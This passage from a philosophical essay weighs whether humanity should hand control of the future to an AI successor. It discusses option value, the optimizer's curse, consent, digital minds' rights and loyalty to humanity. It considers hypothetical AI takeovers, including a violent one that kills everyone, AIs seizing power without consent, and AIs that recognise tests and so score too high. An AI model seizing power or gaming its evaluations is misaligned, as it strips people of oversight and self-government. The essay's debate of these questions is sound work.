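People must also be willing to hand over if the news is good. Let a be the chance that they would. The value of waiting is then 8 + 6a, so waiting beats an immediate handover only if a is more than a third. Someone who plans to refuse every successor, however good, can't justify waiting as a way to keep the choice open, because they have already made it.

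The same example shows when Bentham's Bulldog would be right to doubt that human control is the safer starting point. Suppose people hand over now but have some chance, b, of recovering control if the successor turns out bad, after which their future is worth 10. The handover is then worth 10 + 7.5b, which exceeds 14 if b is above about 53%. So an early handover could be the better choice if people were fairly likely to be able to reverse it.

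But b is the chance of recovering control from a *bad* successor. An AI with excellent values might step down when people asked, but that wouldn't raise b. Bad human rulers also refuse to step down, but under ordinary human control nobody holds all the power yet, so other people can usually stop them. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* rightly treats reversibility as a matter of degree. A handover limited to one city or one industry would be much easier to reverse than a worldwide one.

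### Why the best-looking successor is probably overrated

So far we have assumed that the successor's average of 10 is correct. In practice people would have to estimate it, and they would probably choose the candidate with the highest estimate. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen candidate turns out worse than its estimate on average, even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. This happens because the candidate with the highest estimate has usually been overestimated.

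The online entry *Optimizer's curse* gives their illustration. Three options are all worth 0, and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

This could easily matter for succession. Suppose a company estimates the value of the futures that three candidate AIs would create, and its errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. Even if all three futures would be worth 0, the highest estimate would average about 8.5, which is above a parity bar of 8. With 30 such candidates, it would average about 20. The company could run an honest competition and still recommend an AI whose future would be worth nothing.

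The problem is smaller if the candidates really are very different, because luck then has less influence on which one wins. (In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler replaced some faulty numbers in their paper, but this result survived.)

The usual remedy is to combine each estimate with what people expected before they made it. If the prior expectation and the errors both follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is:

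prior mean + w × (assessment − prior mean), where w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

Suppose people expect successors of a certain kind to be worth 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. They assess one at 20, and the error in their assessments has a standard deviation of 10. The weight w is 25 ÷ (25 + 100) = 0.2, so the corrected estimate is 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 8. If the human-led future is worth 8, a successor must therefore be assessed at 20 to match it.

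| Standard deviation of the error | Assessment needed for a corrected value of 8 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 56 |

Better tests lower the score a successor needs. This gives developers a good reason to invest in testing, since an excellent AI might otherwise fail to convince anyone.

The correction is only as good as the prior, though. If people had expected successors to be worth 15 instead of 5, the same assessment of 20 would give a corrected value of 16, twice the parity bar. If they had expected 0, it would give 4. Because the assessment has a weight of only 0.2, the verdict mostly reflects what people believed before they tested anything. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), which addresses this problem in experiments, warns that such methods are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably most of all for selected results. Companies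 run thousands of experiments and can learn a prior from the earlier ones, but there is no record of past AI successors to learn from.

The errors may also be systematic, since an AI that recognises tests could score too high every time. If assessments were 5 points too high on average, an assessed 20 would count as 15, and the corrected value would fall to 7, below parity.

Estimates of the human-led future's value are also very uncertain, so people should be equally sceptical of them. But nobody chose humanity from 30 candidate species for having the highest score, so this kind of selection affects those estimates less.

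Because estimates tend to be too high, a successor needs an estimated score above 8, but the bar for its true value is still 8. Someone who has already corrected an estimate for this error shouldn't demand a further margin for it. Option value, by contrast, would justify a higher bar even if every estimate were perfect.

### Humanity's longer track record

Some opponents of succession use how long each side has lasted as evidence. They appeal to the Lindy effect, a rule of thumb that the longer something has survived, the longer it will probably continue to survive. For example, a play that people have performed for 400 years will probably outlast one that opened last week.

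Evolution has kept improving living things for billions of years, the argument goes, and humans have inherited whatever made that possible. AI has hardly begun to improve itself without human help. A successor is therefore more likely than humans to stop improving or die out, even if it is much more intelligent. Ants with the brains of pigeons but no instinct to dig nests or look after their young would soon die out, despite being cleverer than ordinary ants. An AI might similarly lack some trait that nobody had realized was important, such as the right balance between changing too little and changing too much.

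The argument depends heavily on when we start counting. In one simple version of the rule, something that has lasted T years has a T ÷ (T + t) chance of lasting another t years. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, so it would have a 99.7% chance of lasting another thousand years. An AI civilisation in its first year would have a 0.1% chance. But nuclear-armed humanity is only about 80 years old, so its chance would be about 7%. The human-led future would also have advanced AI, and humans have almost no record of running such a world.

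Humanity's long survival is also weaker evidence of its resilience than it seems, because only a species that has survived can look back on its record. Nor does long survival show that a species will create a good future; cockroaches have been around much longer than humans. If an AI regime could copy itself and correct its errors, lasting for millions of years with bad values might be a greater danger than dying out.

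The ants do show that intelligence can't replace every other trait, and that designers may leave out something vital without knowing it. That is reason to expect a little less from an untested successor, and to keep humans around who could take over if it failed. Having an AI rule but consult humans whenever it got stuck might not be enough. If its own values were the reason it was stuck, it might not want their help, and they would need real power to change its course.

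### What it costs to wait

The most common complaint about waiting is that it wastes time. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculates that if a civilisation could use the stars of our local supercluster to run simulated minds, every second of delay would lose the potential for about 10^29 human lives. Even if only biological humans counted, the loss would be more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

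Bostrom concludes that people who want to maximise total welfare should care much more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the future, while a catastrophe loses all of it. He estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

On this view, the time lost in the waiting example hardly matters. If the future could last a billion years, a century's delay would reduce its value by a ten-millionth. The 20% risk of catastrophe during the wait matters far more, since it reduces the value of waiting from 17.5 to 14. Bostrom's argument therefore supports whichever choice is safer. If humans were likely to destroy themselves within a century and a successor could prevent this, the argument would support an early handover.

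Delay matters more on person-affecting views, because people alive today will die while they wait. Roughly 60 million of about 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose a good successor would end ageing and disease as soon as it took over, and a bad one would kill everyone. A ten-year wait would then have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by about 7.5 percentage points to save as many of the people alive today as would die during it. On the total view, if the future could last a billion years, a reduction of a millionth of a percentage point would be enough. Bostrom accepts that someone with a person-affecting view would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

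These deaths count against delaying a *handover* only if people can't get the cures without one. People who keep control could ask AI to develop the same medicines. The deaths are a stronger objection to delaying advanced AI itself, because that delay would hold back the medicines whoever was in charge.

Waiting can also close options. The chance for a good handover might be lost if, for example, rival companies released worse AIs that took control first. The OECD describes a similar problem with climate change, where waiting for better science avoids irrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Bentham's Bulldog worries that stopping a handover in the near future would make it less likely ever to happen. Laws against AI rule might be hard to repeal, and politicians might not want to give up power even to an AI that had passed every test.

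Human values could also be locked in during the wait. If survivors had more than about a 30% chance of ending up under a permanent dictatorship that is worth 1 and never hands over, this alone would make waiting worse than an immediate handover.

Smaller problems can add up to the same result. The table starts from the original example and uses the imperfect tests described earlier.

| What goes wrong with waiting | Value of waiting |
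|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the 20% risk of catastrophe | 14 |
| The tests pass 90% of good successors and 20% of bad ones | 12.2 |
| People have only a 60% chance of acting on good news | 11.6 |
| Survivors have a 10% chance of a permanent dictatorship | 12.7 |
| All three problems together | 9.5 |

None of these problems alone would justify an immediate handover, which is worth 10, but together they narrowly would. If we had slightly overrated the successor, and its chance of being good were 20% instead of 25%, an immediate handover would be worth 8 and waiting 8.9, so waiting would be the better choice.

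## What a comparison of value leaves out: living people, consent and loyalty to humanity

Suppose the tests were perfect, waiting would teach nobody anything, and an AI successor's future were worth 80 and the human-led one 8. Some people would still refuse the succession. They might object that the AI would kill people to bring about that future, that nobody had asked them, or that they are human and want humans to carry on. It isn't obvious that a bigger difference in value would answer any of these objections.

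On the total view, a tiny improvement to the future can justify enormous harm. In a review of Samuel Scheffler's book *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves uses a fairly conservative estimate of 10^16 future people. On a broadly utilitarian account, she writes, making all their lives 0.00001% worse would be roughly as bad as wiping out a tenth of the population. She isn't discussing AI succession, but by the same arithmetic, a successor that made a future of that size 0.00001% better could kill hundreds of millions of people without lowering total value, and most people will think that this calculation leaves something out.

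### People alive now

On common person-affecting views, creating trillions of happy successors can't make up for harm to people who are already alive. Suppose the successor's future would contain 80 trillion more years of good life than the human-led one, not counting the lives of the 8 billion people alive now. The table adds illustrative figures for the effect on those people.

| Route to succession | Good years gained or lost by each living person | Total for living people | Total for everyone |
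|---|---|---|---|
| Violent takeover that kills everyone | −40 | −320 billion | +79.68 trillion |
| Peaceful handover with everyone provided for | +8 | +64 billion | +80.06 trillion |
| Slow replacement over generations | −1 | −8 billion | +79.99 trillion |

On the total view, these routes differ little in value, because the last column varies by less than half a per cent. For someone who counts only people alive today, the takeover is a catastrophe and the handover is a gain, assuming that each person gets 10 extra years from better medicine and loses the equivalent of 2 by no longer governing themselves. If people could get the same medicine without a handover, the handover would leave them the equivalent of 2 years worse off.

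Slow replacement of the kind Shiller proposes is harder to judge because nobody dies early. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) explain in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that the philosophers Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick deny that preventing people from coming into existence makes extinction wrong. They argue that nobody has an interest in being brought into existence.

Finneron-Burns considered four possible reasons why human extinction might be wrong:

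- Millions of people would never be born.
- Rational life and civilisation would disappear.
- Existing people would suffer pain or death.
- People would suffer various psychological traumas.

She assessed these reasons using contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject. She accepted only the last two, because only they give some individual a complaint. By this standard, a violent takeover is clearly wrong, but a generous handover may not be. A slow replacement is wrong if living through it would be traumatic.

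In *The Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler (2012) discusses P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile. Everyone can live out a normal lifespan, yet he finds it plausible that such a world would sink into apathy and despair. Cancer researchers would lose most of their reason to work, since few patients would be left to benefit. Even reading or a good meal might lose some of its appeal. He concludes that, in some respects, it matters more to people that strangers will exist after them than that they themselves survive.

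James's infertile world has no successors of any kind, and AI successors might make human extinction easier to accept. A novelist could hope for AI readers, and a choir could hope that AIs would keep singing its songs. The cancer researcher would still have no future patients. Scheffler also thinks people find the future less alien if someone they care about will be there, because it then seems "more like a party one had to leave early". People who had grown up with AI friends might feel this way about a future without humans, but people forced into such a future probably wouldn't.

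The best reply to the objection from living people is that a successor could compensate them. An AI with the resources of a galaxy could use a negligible share of those resources to give everyone alive a long and comfortable life. It would also have to look after people born during the transition, since the last few thousand humans might be very lonely. The objection therefore rules out a murderous takeover, however good its results, and means that any other successor must treat people well. If a successor does that, the objection doesn't raise the standard for the rest of the future.

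Someone can think the takeover is wrong without accepting a person-affecting view. A surgeon must not kill a healthy patient for organs that would save five others, and most people who believe this also think saving five lives is better than saving one.

### Who could authorise a permanent handover

A successor could leave every living person better off and still wrong them by taking power without asking. Most people object to a dictator even if he governs well. But it is hard to say whose permission would be enough.

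An AI company has no authority to give away anyone's government except its own. An elected government has some authority, but voters lend it for a few years and can take it back. A worldwide referendum would be better, but if 70% of 8 billion people voted in favour, the other 2.4 billion would live under a ruler they had rejected. Losing a vote is usually tolerable partly because the losers can win the next one, and after a permanent handover there may be no later vote that counts. Requiring everyone to agree would be too strict, because one person could block even a handover that would save the rest.

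A reasonable standard lies somewhere in between. Large and lasting majorities might be enough if dissenters could keep places they govern themselves. Voters would also have to know what they were agreeing to. AI can already out-argue champion debaters, so a vote after a campaign run by the candidate AI would deserve some suspicion.

Bentham's Bulldog describes another route, in which people with different moral views all agree to let wise AIs decide because each expects the AIs to side with them. They can't all be right, but the agreement can still be valid. Two neighbours can agree to let a judge settle their dispute when each expects to win, and the loser is still bound. Such an agreement is fair if everyone involved knows they might lose, but it would be unfair if the AI had privately promised each side victory.

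He also thinks a handover could happen gradually, much as each generation takes over from the last without anyone deciding that it should. A handover like this would involve no consent. But he expects some definite decisions along the way, such as whether to give AIs control of the legal system, and people could vote on those.

Supporters of succession can reply that the unborn can't vote on anything, so human generations also bind their descendants without asking them. People choose their children's language, country and debts, and some of what they do is permanent, such as driving the dodo to extinction. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the unborn must consent to every lasting decision, because they haven't consented to human rule either. But descendants can change most of what they inherit, and when they can't, they tend to regard it as damage their ancestors did rather than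 a precedent to follow.

Bentham's Bulldog suspects that democratic participation matters only because it leads to better decisions. He points out that people already let representatives decide for them, deny children the vote, and don't ask the public which cancer treatments to develop. These are fair examples of people accepting decisions they didn't make. But voters can dismiss their representatives, patients can refuse a treatment, and children get the vote when they grow up. Humans under a permanent successor would never gain the power to decide for themselves.

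He also argues that if taking power from humans were wrong, AIs with better moral judgment would realise this and leave people more freedom. Perhaps they would, but returning power they took without permission wouldn't show that they were entitled to take it.

If consent matters for its own sake, it restricts how succession may happen without raising how valuable a successor must be. A successor worth 9 might be acceptable if people had freely chosen it, even if one worth 90 would be unacceptable because it seized power. The restriction probably has exceptions. Doctors operate on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die because they can reasonably assume that she would agree. If a catastrophe were about to kill everyone and only an AI in charge could prevent it, people could similarly assume that humanity would agree to put the AI in charge.

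### Whether keeping power would disenfranchise digital minds

Bentham's Bulldog turns the complaint about consent around. He thinks human control would exclude far more beings than a handover would:

1. Nearly all future beings that can feel will probably be digital. He cites an estimate from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, though he warns against taking the number literally.
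2. Humans who kept power might well neglect the interests of many of these minds.
3. AIs would be more likely to take those interests into account.
4. A handover would therefore benefit at least billions of beings for every human who lost a say.

He adds that in a world with very many digital minds, people could prevent a handover only by denying those minds political rights.

The argument depends on someone creating all these minds. A couple who decide not to have children haven't deprived anyone of the vote. Likewise, humans could keep control without disenfranchising anyone if they created few digital minds, or none that could feel. This would take strict laws, which competition between companies or countries might make hard to enforce. His argument is much stronger if enormous numbers of digital minds will be created whatever people do.

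The second step is plausible, given how humans treat farm animals. But it is mainly about neglect, and people can protect beings who don't vote, as they do with children. If humans passed and enforced good laws for digital minds, much of the supposed benefit of a handover would disappear. The value of the human-led future also already includes the expected suffering of neglected minds. Someone who has lowered that value from 8 to 4 because of this suffering shouldn't count it again as a separate argument about rights.

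As for the third step, a handover wouldn't necessarily give digital minds a say. If a few superintelligences made all the important decisions, a digital warehouse worker would still have no vote. Bentham's Bulldog would prefer digital minds in general to have political rights. Yet he also wants power to go only to AIs that have proved wise and reflective, and giving a vote to every mind that can feel would include many that were neither. It would also give more votes to anyone who could copy minds that would vote their way. He could propose that developers be required to build only virtuous minds, but then the developers, or whoever regulated them, would be choosing the electorate.

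His view of voting also seems inconsistent. If it is acceptable to take power from humans because they would decide badly, merely lacking a vote can't be a grave wrong to a digital mind that would also decide badly. He can consistently reply that what matters is how well rulers treat everyone, but then the argument is about results again, and he would have to show that the successor would produce better ones.

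He is right that if humans created a quadrillion conscious workers and kept all the power for themselves, they would be ruling those workers without their consent. People who reject AI rule because humans haven't consented to it would then have to share power with digital minds or be careful about creating them.

### Preferring humans without calling them better

Nina Panickssery begins *Why I am not a successionist* by conceding that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans. She still opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her own family. She wouldn't have her relatives sterilised or killed so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. Nor does she think that everyone else should prefer her family to theirs.

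Panickssery accepts gradual change if each generation endorses the next and develops from the one before, as humans developed from their ape ancestors. She contrasts this with a hypothetical in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The llamas might run it well, but the chimps would have little reason to welcome the takeover.

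She says biology has hardwired this preference into her. That explains the preference but doesn't justify it, since biology also gives people urges to hurt their rivals. A better defence is that most people who reflect on their love for their children are glad to have it, while many who reflect on their urge to hurt rivals try to control it.

Greaves raises a similar problem for Scheffler, who thinks people have four kinds of reason to care about future generations:

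- **Interest:** much of what people do would lose value if nobody came after them.
- **Love:** people love humanity and don't want to see it destroyed.
- **Valuation:** people value things such as singing, friendship and jokes, which would disappear along with humanity.
- **Reciprocity:** the present and future generations depend on each other.

Greaves objects that some of these, especially love and valuation, seem to describe how people already care without showing why they should. She suggests that we care about future people because we recognise that they matter whether or not we care. If so, a conscious AI whose life went equally well should presumably matter too. Of the four, only love of humanity clearly requires humans. An AI that sang, made friends and told good jokes could preserve much of what people value in human life.

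Like Bernard Williams, Sigal Samuel denies in Vox that anyone could rank humans and AIs from a cosmic point of view. Value is "always value to someone", she writes, and humans are valuable to humans. This is a good answer to people who speak as if replacing humans would benefit the universe itself, but AIs could equally say that AIs are valuable to AIs, just as they could adopt Williams's appeal to loyalty. Many utilitarians would accept that a happy life is good because it is good for whoever lives it, and then add up the good in all the lives. If Samuel is right, people must say whom a future would be good for, but that doesn't by itself favour humans.

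It is also unclear whom loyalty to humanity should cover. Samuel rejects the idea that humans have a fixed nature, pointing out that even farming changed the shape of human jaws. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, because she thinks this reflects what many people value. On her definition, humanity would end if AIs or uploaded minds replaced humans, even if they could do everything humans can. Bostrom instead defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and Toby Ord would include any new kinds of moral agent that humans gave rise to.

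Finneron-Burns even claims that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. Taken literally, this means that a galaxy of AIs happily making music would be no better than an empty one. The claim is easier to accept if it is about what loyalty to humanity gives people reason to want.

Her definition also requires more than survival for humanity to continue. She imagines a virus that leaves people alive but unable to reason, and concludes that humanity would have ended. A successor that kept humans as contented pets might therefore end humanity without killing anyone.

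### How far loyalty can go

Critics call such preferences speciesism, as Page reportedly did in his quarrel with Musk. Whether the charge is fair depends on how people act on the preference. A father may spend his savings on his own daughter's education even if other children need the money more, but he may not steal from them to pay for it. Similarly, people loyal to humanity could refuse to build a successor and keep governing themselves, but their loyalty wouldn't entitle them to torture digital minds or work them to death.

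Loyalty to humanity is easiest to defend before the trillions of successor AIs exist, because on person-affecting views nobody is worse off for never being created. If the AIs already existed and needed some of the resources humans controlled, they would have claims of their own, and humans would need a better reason for refusing than that the AIs weren't human.

Partiality also normally has a limit. A mother may save her son before two strangers, but few people think she may let a million strangers die to save him. Someone whose loyalty to humanity is limited in this way will set a higher bar than an impartial observer, but a good enough successor could still meet it. No successor could qualify if humans had unlimited priority. Panickssery doesn't quite give them that, since she would accept a worthy successor if extinction were nearly inevitable.

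*Why prevent human extinction?* (2024) opposes giving humanity's existence value beyond the welfare of future lives. One reason for caution is that loyalty to humanity can conflict with loyalty to humans. Finneron-Burns admits that people might have to suffer so that the species could last longer. Matthew Barnett gives an example in which delaying a cure for ageing by 100 years would reduce the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, but billions of people would die waiting. Someone might accept that delay out of devotion to the species, but would probably refuse it if they were devoted to the people in it.

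Some people loyal to humanity would reject such calculations. Scheffler observes that if people learned the Earth was about to be destroyed, few would add up the joy and suffering the destruction would end to decide whether to be upset. Loyalty might similarly lead people to reject an AI successor without calculating the value of its future. But even they would probably compare the two futures if the human-led one were bad enough. If it held centuries of torture and the AI's future were happy, it would be strange to choose the torture just because the victims would be human.
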